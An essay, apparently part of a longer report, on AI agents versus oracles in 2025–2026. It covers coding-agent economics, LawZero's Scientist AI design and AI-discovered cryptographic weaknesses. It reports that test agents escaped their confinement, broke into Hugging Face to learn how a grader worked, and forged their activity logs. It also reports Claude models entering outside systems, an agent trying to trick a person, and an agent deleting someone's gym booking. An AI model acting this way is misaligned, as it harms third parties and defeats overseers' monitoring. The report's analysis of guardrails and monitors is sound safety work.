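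Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model four months later and let anyone download it. A reasoning model can still be an oracle by interface. Its answers improve when it spends longer on a calculation, which is one of the internal choices on Gwern's list. But developers train these models by rewarding correct results, and they can train an agent the same way by rewarding finished tasks.

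Anthropic's computer use feature let Claude look at a screen, move the cursor and type. It completed 14.9% of the everyday computer tasks in OSWorld, while people completed about 72%. Anthropic was early with a product that failed most of the time, and it lost its lead three months later, when OpenAI's Operator reached 38%.

Coding agents were the first agents to earn large sums. A program either runs or fails, so a developer can reward the agent automatically during training, and a customer can check much of its work the same way. The argument about speed is strongest for work like this, where success is measurable. Rivals copied Claude Code within a few months, but they didn't take its customers as quickly. According to survey data cited by the investment site inter.capital, Claude handled between 42% and 54% of companies' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI.

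Anthropic extended the idea to office work in January 2026 with Claude Cowork, which reads files, operates applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company's claim that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chatbot so that users can ask a question and then assign a long task in the same conversation.

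The tasks also grew longer. The evaluation group METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and rates a model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put the best model of early 2025 at about 50 minutes and found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. By then, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These figures measure different things, but progress at least kept pace with the earlier trend.

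### What customers paid for

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest financial picture, because the company had to publish them before selling shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, credits the growth mainly to business customers and Claude Code. By his figures, the company's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May.

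It is harder to say how much of this money paid for actions rather than answers. Claude Code had a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to inter.capital. The November figure was about a ninth of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest came from businesses that connect their own software to Claude, including both agents and programs that only answer questions.

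Rijo gives a more direct comparison from the same filing. Users of Claude's enterprise version who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while 11,900 customers spent more than $100,000 each. A coding agent may run for hours and use far more computing power than answering a question, so the difference in spending partly reflects higher computing costs, which companies still chose to pay.

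Customers could also leave. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, down from about 144% in the second, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who used an early figure of 45%, blames the slowdown partly on several Claude models that users disliked and on the strength of OpenAI's competing model, Astra. Revenue still grew by nearly half in three months, but if he is right, a large share of the coding market gives a developer little protection once a rival's agent works better.

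Mowshowitz also points to a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. Claude already writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). A developer that restricted itself to oracles would therefore lose agents both as a product and as help with its own work. Its engineers would have to copy code out of a chat window and run the tests themselves, while a rival's agents did the work overnight. Gwern's prediction that users of agents would outcompete users of tools therefore applies to AI developers too.

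### Eleven days for half a million lines

One example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. One engineer supervised Claude, and the port took 11 days.

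Suppose the engineer had insisted on reading all of it. At 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day, reading 535,000 lines would take about 134 working days. With the agent's 11 days, the project would take 145 days. If a new model halved the agent's time, the project would still take 139.5 days, a saving of less than 4%. Almost all the benefit of a faster agent depends on the engineer not reading most of what it writes.

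An oracle could have translated the same code one file at a time. The engineer would have had to paste each file into place, run it, copy the errors back and ask again, perhaps thousands of times. Letting the system run the code itself removes that work, even if its translations are no better than the oracle's.

The example is unusually favorable to agents for two reasons. First, the old program shows how the new one should behave, so the engineer can run the same tests on both and compare the results. Most projects have no such standard, and tests are no safeguard if the agent can alter them, as in Schneier's example. Second, Anthropic owned both the agent and the program, so it had strong reasons to make the project succeed and to publicize it.

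### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and because training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating, they looked for solutions elsewhere. OpenAI had meant many of them to work alone, but they found ways to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its most advanced training.

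Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a different cause for these. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. They mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases that were not designed as experiments.

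The British government's AI Security Institute also saw agents from both companies take unauthorised actions in its tests. One agent tried to trick a person into running harmful code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had both reduced their usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often the products that customers use will misbehave. They are better evidence of how reliable confinement is. In their 2017 paper on oracles, Armstrong and his co-author assumed perfect confinement to see what would follow from it. In 2026, one company's models found flaws in their confinement, and another company had left its models a way out that nobody had noticed.

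The incidents also bear on the old disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers to find the answers to a test, which is the kind of unintended method he had warned about. This supports his warning about agents given a question to answer. But these agents could already run code and had learned from rewards for completing tasks. The incidents don't show how his critics' simpler machine would behave, because a predictor that can't act and isn't rewarded for success might behave quite differently.

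A person could have carried out similar attacks by following a text-only system's advice step by step, but that misuse would have required somebody who wanted to attack. The agents were given an ordinary instruction to pass a test and carried out an attack that nobody wanted, faster than the people responsible could follow.

Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, said in October that its AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Euronews. In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, though its spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI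 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) explains that the case is legally difficult because the EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested when the incidents happened. The Commission might still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly revenue, or about 11 days' worth. A developer that expected slower testing to put it several months behind a rival might lose less money by paying the fine. It would also have to consider other consequences, including lawsuits and the loss of customers' trust.

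### The people who still ask questions

Most of the more than one billion people who now use AI have never given it a task as large as rewriting half a million lines of code. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) sorted a large sample of messages by purpose. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked for a piece of work such as a draft email, and 11% did neither. The requests for work mostly produced text, and a person then decided whether to use it. The data stop in mid-2025, before office agents spread, but they cover the period when browser and coding agents first went on sale.

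Answering questions also remained a large business. Although Anthropic gained the most from coding agents, an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* described Claude as strong among companies but "not competitive as a consumer AI platform". A person who wants to know whether a rash needs a doctor gains little from a system that can operate a computer, so an oracle has no obvious commercial disadvantage for this kind of use.

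Agents also fell short of good human work where success was hard to measure. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Against Epoch's standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

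In advanced chess, the human partner eventually did more harm than good, but at Epoch in late 2026 people were still improving the agents' work. An organisation that let these agents publish research unchecked would work faster but produce worse reports, and its customers might notice. Saving time, which motivated the Bun rewrite, is worth much less when somebody has to repair the result.

### Competition or capability

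*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI companies try to make their systems act like agents because it makes business sense and users want it. This demand is weak evidence that a race produced agents, because a company with no rivals would have had the same reason to build them. If the director will pay ten times as much for a program that runs the berths as for one that recommends a schedule, a monopolist will sell him the first kind too.

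The timing of useful agents depended mostly on what the models could do. Auto-GPT appeared in the spring of 2023, when the idea of an agent was already popular, but it failed because its underlying model kept losing track of the task. Computer use reached the market in 2024 and failed at most tasks. Coding agents became a large business only after reasoning models had improved. If competition had been enough, developers would have been selling useful agents two years earlier.

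Competition explains the speed of imitation better. Rivals responded to each of the five steps in the table within about six months, and usually sooner. Some of them must already have been working on the same idea, since three months is too short to build a browser agent from nothing, but a rival's launch gave them a reason to release what they had. The clearest case is Google's decision to open a chatbot to the public after holding one back for more than a year. Competition there led to the release of an oracle by interface, which suggests that a race can make developers less careful with oracles as well as agents.

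No leading company that could build agents chose to sell only answers, so there is no direct evidence of whether a company that held back in this way would have lost customers to its competitors. Anthropic's figures suggest that it would have missed most of the growth in coding and done its own research more slowly. It might have kept many users who had questions, but by the end of 2026 it would have been competing for them with applications that answer the question and then offer to do the task.

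## Scientist AI: an attempt to build an oracle without goals

In February 2025, while the leading companies were turning chatbots into agents, Yoshua Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. Scientist AI would develop theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio and his colleagues hoped that scientists would use it for research, that developers would use it to check what agents were about to do, and that it would eventually help people build superintelligent AI more safely.

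That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build it. The 2025 paper argues for the design without equations. Bengio and colleagues added the mathematics in mid-2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which focuses on one component, the Predictor. They want the Predictor to be an oracle by motivation, with no preference about the effects of its answers.

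### Turning documents into records

An ordinary language model learns by predicting how human-written text continues. Some of that text expresses a wish to survive, to win or to deceive, and Bengio and colleagues worry that a model may pick up such drives by imitation. Rewarding the model for answers that raters like can also give it goals that nobody specified.

The first step in their design is to rewrite the training data, which they call contextualisation. Most documents become records that a named source said something at a particular time. One of their examples is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but the record that the society made it is true. Rewriting also turns "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into "Yoshua said 'Hello!'", which can be either. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven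 statements enter the data as facts.

The system then has to work out which claims are true. A model called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that could account for each record, which must include the claim itself. Suppose a haulage firm tells the port that its lorries arrived at noon. The Explainer might propose "the lorries arrived at noon" and "the firm wants to avoid a late fee". The Predictor then estimates the probability that each statement is true.

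These estimates should follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the probability that the lorries arrived at noon starts at 50%, and the firm would report a noon arrival 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The report raises the probability to 75%. If the gate camera then shows an empty road at noon, which would happen 5% of the time if the lorries were there and 95% of the time if they weren't, the probability falls to about 14%.

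In symbols, the target is

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the set of n records, and P₀ gives the probabilities before the system has seen any records. P₀ covers every causal theory that somebody could write down in words, mathematics or code, and it favours short ones. No computer could calculate P_n exactly, so the Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate it. Its estimate is Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior probabilities, the data and the model, and not on what the answers will cause. An honest answer can still be wrong.

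### Training that ignores what answers cause

During training, a score J(Q) measures how far the Predictor is from its target, and equals zero only when Q matches P_n everywhere. The central rule, which the paper calls consequence-invariant training, is that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens after people receive its answers. For example, LawZero could not choose between two saved versions of the Predictor by comparing how their forecasts had performed in use. It could add those outcomes to the records for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary data.

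Armstrong's counterfactual oracle also keeps readers' reactions out of the reward, but its developer has to discard some answers unread and wait for the outcome before scoring them. The Predictor requires neither because it learns from records that already exist.

People will still react to its forecasts. The 2025 paper suggested asking what would happen in an imagined world where the AI did not exist or had no influence. The 2026 version instead requires the Predictor to take its own influence into account. A forecast q is consistent if

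q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where "do(Q̃(y | x) = q)" means that the system publishes q. The forecast must still be the Predictor's answer after it has allowed for people reading it. For the company whose profit is 70% of its undisturbed level plus 60% of the published forecast, the same condition selects 10.5 and rejects 6.

Sometimes several forecasts are consistent with their own effects. A prediction that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail, while a prediction that it is sound keeps depositors calm. The scaffold, the program code around the Predictor, then chooses between the forecasts using explicit rules that people write and can audit. One rule might be to choose the forecast that leads to less harm. That rule would give the system as a whole a preference between the two futures, although the Predictor would still have none.

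Bengio and colleagues also define formally what it means to have no stake in the future. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts affect which way it goes. A Predictor without a stake must treat mirror-image futures alike. If it nudges the number towards +5 on one side of zero, it must nudge it equally towards −5 on the other, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from everywhere. But it could steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The definition excludes many goals but not all, and they concede that outsiders would find it hard to tell from a system's behaviour alone whether it meets the definition.

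### How the guardrail decides

An honest answer can be dangerous, for instance if it explains how to disable the port's collision alarms. The designers therefore specify a harm, H, such as a serious accident. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of the two cases.

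Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer and 1% if it gives it. The calculation is

ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −4.6 − (−6.9) = 2.3.

If the designers have set the threshold, α, at 1, the guardrail withholds the answer, because 2.3 is above the threshold.

A threshold of 1 allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7, so the increase in probability it permits depends on how likely the harm already was.

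| Chance of harm if the system withholds the answer | Highest chance the guardrail allows |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 73% |

The rule is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. It would block an answer that raised the chance of an accident from 0.1% to 1%, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 70%. This suits a catastrophe that should almost never happen, but works less well for a port in a storm, where an accident is already likely and the director would want more caution.

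Small increases can also add up. Ten answers in a row that each raise the log-odds of an accident by 0.9 would all pass, but together they would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 89%. To address this, Bengio and colleagues set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. They suggest that a system could keep a running risk budget, but leave the details to later work.

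The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable when someone requests a weapon design, but if the director asks whether a crane is about to collapse, silence could be more dangerous than answering. According to the paper, such cases need a separate analysis.

### What the theorem bounds

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated harm in the right places could let a disaster through. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, its use would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that training produces one:

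probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

We can sort all the Predictors that random initial settings could produce into narrow bands by their score J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million at every stage of training. If C_bad were instead a billion, the upper bound would be 1, so the theorem would place no limit on that chance.

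The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to establish that the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly. They expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, and R_shell to be small because serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together.

They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful replies to each, so the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

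That figure depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason, and the relevant probability would be that of one mistaken belief. The theorem itself does not assume independence, as the paper notes. The appendix also says that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the score. Experiments are needed to find out whether neural networks make this kind of systematic error about harm.

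The paper proposes some tests of the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts and search those with similar scores for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot sample many accurate ones at random and count how many are dangerous.

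The safety case also requires that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched P_n perfectly, and that nobody chose the records or the prior in order to cause harm. The theorem defines danger by what P_n can foresee, so if the records contain no hint that a new chemical is toxic, a perfectly honest Predictor may approve its release.

Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of that sort, deliberate misuse, several Predictors interacting, and agents that use the Predictor as a component. The last exclusion matters because such an agent looks easy to build. A programmer could generate a hundred plans, ask the Predictor how likely each is to bankrupt the neighbouring port, and write a loop that carries out the best one. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* argued that turning an oracle into an agent would take new technical work. Much of that work would already be done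 if a Predictor could forecast the consequences of any proposed action.

### Objections and replies

The paper answers several objections. The first, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is that a system trying to predict accurately will seek more computers or change the world to make it easier to predict. The paper replies that training scores the Predictor's answers against a target determined by a fixed set of records. Taking over a data centre next year would not improve that score, so training does not reward the attempt. This is a good answer to the claim that the objective rewards seizing resources, and it goes further than the critics who proposed a simple predictor in 2008 because it also covers forecasts that people read and act on.

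A network might still acquire a goal by accident. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can produce a system with an internal objective different from the one its developers chose. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a Predictor would have to misjudge harm in a coordinated way, which would be rare and would usually worsen its score. This reply is strongest for harms that need thousands of misjudgements, and weaker where one is enough, such as approving a single order for a dangerous virus. The argument covers that case only if the misjudgement is very large.

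In 2021, Paul Christiano and two colleagues described a related problem, which is that an AI's answers may not reveal what it has learned. A Predictor might contain accurate information about a planned sabotage and still report that the port is safe. Bengio and colleagues try to remedy this with the Explainer, which has to state the reasons behind an estimate. The Predictor assigns a probability to each reason, and these probabilities determine the final answer, so a plausible story that doesn't support the conclusion should worsen the score. Bengio and colleagues admit that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may hold information it cannot express in words.

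Another objection is that the Predictor might learn to treat "true" as meaning "widely believed", because almost all its data outside mathematics and the sciences would enter as claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour facts over popular beliefs, because one fact can explain many claims. If a port flooded in March, the flood would explain news reports in several languages, insurance claims and the port director's emails. The researchers treat this expectation as a premise to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives the same answer when someone rephrases or translates a question. A popular myth is a harder test, because one widely copied mistake can also explain many claims.

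### What LawZero has published

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers, and none of them tests a working Scientist AI. One is the 2025 proposal, another is a non-technical overview, and the third reports an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it was. The models often identified it perfectly. Developers use one of the types of disturbance they tested during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently. This is a reason to worry about ordinary models, but it doesn't show that LawZero's alternative works.

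The 2026 safety paper contains no experiments either. It describes what contextualisation must achieve but provides no finished program that does it. There is still no figure for how accurately a Scientist AI predicts, how many harmful actions its guardrail would catch or how many harmless ones it would block. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026.

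LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

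### What a developer would give up

A company that adopted the design would have to train a new model from scratch, because its existing language models learned from raw text and the safety argument requires a Predictor that has learned only from contextualised records. Bengio and colleagues therefore do not start from an existing model, although they suggest that adapting one could be a useful experiment. The company would have to rewrite its training data and pay for the training before it knew whether the new model could compete.

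Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would, in principle, lose no knowledge compared with an ordinary language model, because with the same data and computing power it could also predict the next word. A user could ask how likely it is that the next word in a document is "berth", then repeat the question for every other word. They present this ability as a requirement for a future implementation and have not tested it. A developer who generated text this way would be imitating human writers again, which contextualisation was supposed to avoid.

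The developer would also lose training methods that its rivals rely on. It could not train the Predictor on users' ratings or reward it for finishing tasks in the real world, as developers do with coding agents. If people abandoned the product because its answers were hard to understand, the developer could rewrite the scaffold but not train the Predictor to please them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, although the scaffold could supply earlier conversations as context.

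LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the Predictor, but customers want more than accuracy. A guardrail meant to withhold risky answers makes the product less useful to them whenever it withholds a harmless one. A competitor that trains its AI on customer satisfaction will probably have a more pleasant product.

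Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system that cannot experiment, search or use tools would lose to one that can. They reply that the scaffold can do these things while the Predictor only predicts. At the port, the scaffold could look up the tides, run a simulation and propose a new schedule, and the Predictor would estimate the results. This could provide much of what an agent offers, but the complete system would then be an agent, and the theorem does not cover it. The published safety argument applies less to a product as its developer adds more of these abilities to compete.

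### A guardrail for other companies' agents

LawZero may not need to compete with agents directly. Iulian Serban, its head of research and development, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of the systems Scientist AI would monitor. Customers could keep the agents they already use and add a check that blocks actions above a chosen level of risk.

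In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe how this would work for a software patch. An agent proposes to install the patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, to interrupt an essential service and to open a new security hole. Depending on these estimates, the surrounding software installs the patch, asks a person or falls back on a safer option.

This automatic check could overcome much of the speed disadvantage that made oracles unattractive. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in an hour. The director would need nearly 17 hours to approve them at a minute each, while the Predictor would need a little over eight minutes at half a second each. Mistakes would matter more than the delay, because a guardrail that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions would interrupt the agent ten times an hour, and many customers would switch it off.

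Lu and Bengio also report an everyday failure that such a guardrail might have prevented. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list. The man asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. Even a modest Predictor might have foreseen this, but the guardrail would have blocked the action only if its designers had thought to count losing a place on a waiting list as harm.

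The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, by Lu and Bengio's account, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a shortcut to the test's answers and wrongly believed that an automatic grader would inspect their activity records and reject answers obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so they could make their results look legitimate. Some also developed a way to make the records show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

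Those agents worked hard to evade a check that did not exist. They might also try to evade a real guardrail, and even an honest Predictor may report that an agent's actions are safe if it receives a false record of them. Lu and Bengio therefore also recommend separate controls, including a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel the agent cannot alter.

The design might have done better in Anthropic's three incidents, where the models had been told that they had no internet access. Contextualisation would record this as something a person said, so the Predictor could still infer from other evidence that the connection was real. An agent that took the statement as fact would be more likely to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

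The most promising customers for a guardrail are organisations that would pay for an agent's mistakes themselves. A hospital or a port might prefer a check from a body that doesn't also sell the agent. The large developers have less reason to buy one, because they can build their own monitors, they know their models better than LawZero does, and a guardrail that stops their agents too often would make their products look worse. A guardrail that worked well could increase the demand for agents, since customers put off by the risk would have less reason to wait.

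To be useful, the guardrail would also have to keep up with those agents. A Predictor that is worse at computer security than the agent it checks may not recognize a strange command as an attack. LawZero must therefore improve its Predictor about as quickly as much richer companies improve their agents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in the equivalent of LawZero's new government funding in less than four days, on average. LawZero is at a similar disadvantage in competing for researchers, and in October Bengio appealed directly to the leading companies' employees to leave (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026).

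LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, but its largest announced funding comes from the governments of Canada and Germany, which have interests of their own. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described the investment as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". If LawZero succeeds, the two governments will have helped build a powerful oracle as well as a safety check for companies' agents.

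## Answers as a source of state power: code-breaking and military advice in 2026

A government could benefit from a powerful oracle without letting it act. Canada and Germany may one day have such an oracle through LawZero. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried about what the first owners of a superintelligent oracle might ask it. By the end of 2026, language models had found weaknesses in the codes that protect private messages, and American officers were consulting them about what to bomb. In both cases, people decided what to do with the answers.

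### A proof with no practical use

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain puzzles. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) opens with the problem of how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions on n switches. Each condition mentions three switches, as in "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on", and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition.

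Trying every setting of n switches takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Cleverer methods take fewer, but according to the hypothesis, the work in the worst case must still grow by at least some fixed percentage, however small, with each added switch. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose work grows more slowly than that. The o(n) in its running time stands for a quantity that, as a fraction of n, approaches zero as n grows. If that quantity were the square root of n, for example, 100 switches would take about a thousand steps.

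The real saving is far smaller. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's version saves any work. That version tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. This number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit.

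A state that had kept OpenAI's algorithm secret would therefore not have been able to break codes any faster. The proof was more useful as a sign of what the models might find next. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies said in a joint statement that the models' ability to solve such problems had "real implications" for the systems that secure communications.

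### Weaknesses in codes

Anthropic had reported more practical results in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message, and HAWK's designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that the scheme had survived two years of expert review. For HAWK's smallest test version, the improved attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers withdrew HAWK from the American government's standards process. No working system relied on HAWK, so the answer helped defenders without giving attackers a way into any system.

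In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, working with human cryptographers, had made old 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack. RSA protects messages and signatures with numbers that are hard to factor, and larger numbers give more protection. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure. The finding mainly endangered organisations that had never replaced their 1,024-bit keys.

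OpenAI and Anthropic had also kept a finding about cryptography secret. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that tests of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken today's encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outside experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

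Asking an oracle to break a code is a request for a solution, but it leaves much less room for misunderstanding than asking how to get rid of a port's queue. The answer is also often easy to check, because the system's owner can try the proposed key on a message. Armstrong recommended checkable answers as a protection against a misaligned oracle, but here they also make misuse easier, because a spy agency can benefit from a system it doesn't trust.

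An agency might need a secret code-breaking method only briefly. The NSA warns, in an advisory quoted in Tsai's (2026) *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose an agency has stored ten years of a rival's messages and can decrypt a year's worth each day. It could read the entire archive in ten days. If the rival switched to a better code on the eleventh day, it would protect only its future messages. The agency would still need the computing power, so a poor state could learn the same method and be unable to use it.

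### How long the results stayed exclusive

Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its paper the next day, describing the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. If Anthropic's model was first, it led by at most ten days. OpenAI's model could have led by longer, because OpenAI may have had its result well before announcing it.

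The one-day gap between the two publications is weak evidence of the size of the lead. Anthropic had held the result for more than a week, and its rival's announcement gave it a reason to publish. Once the proofs were public, any other laboratory could study them.

An estimate based on one near-tie on a famous problem may also be too short. Both companies had good reason to try that problem, but a model might find a weakness in an obscure code that no rival had thought to examine. Publications don't reliably reveal such discoveries. Birch noticed in October that none of the 376 mathematical papers OpenAI had just released concerned cryptography, and it later emerged that the company had been finding weaknesses in codes.

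Anthropic and OpenAI say that their researchers found those weaknesses "separately" in recent months, but they have not given exact dates or said whether they found the same ones. If the weaknesses were different, each company may have had a secret to itself. According to VandeHei, Google, to a lesser extent than the other two, had also told the government of faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved, and private talks had been going on since the summer. The ability to make such discoveries was therefore probably exclusive to one company for a few months at most. It is unknown how far behind the Chinese laboratories were, and the two companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

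The companies reported their findings, so the American government also benefited from both. A state with several leading developers on its territory doesn't need to know which will be first, as long as they all tell it what they find. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

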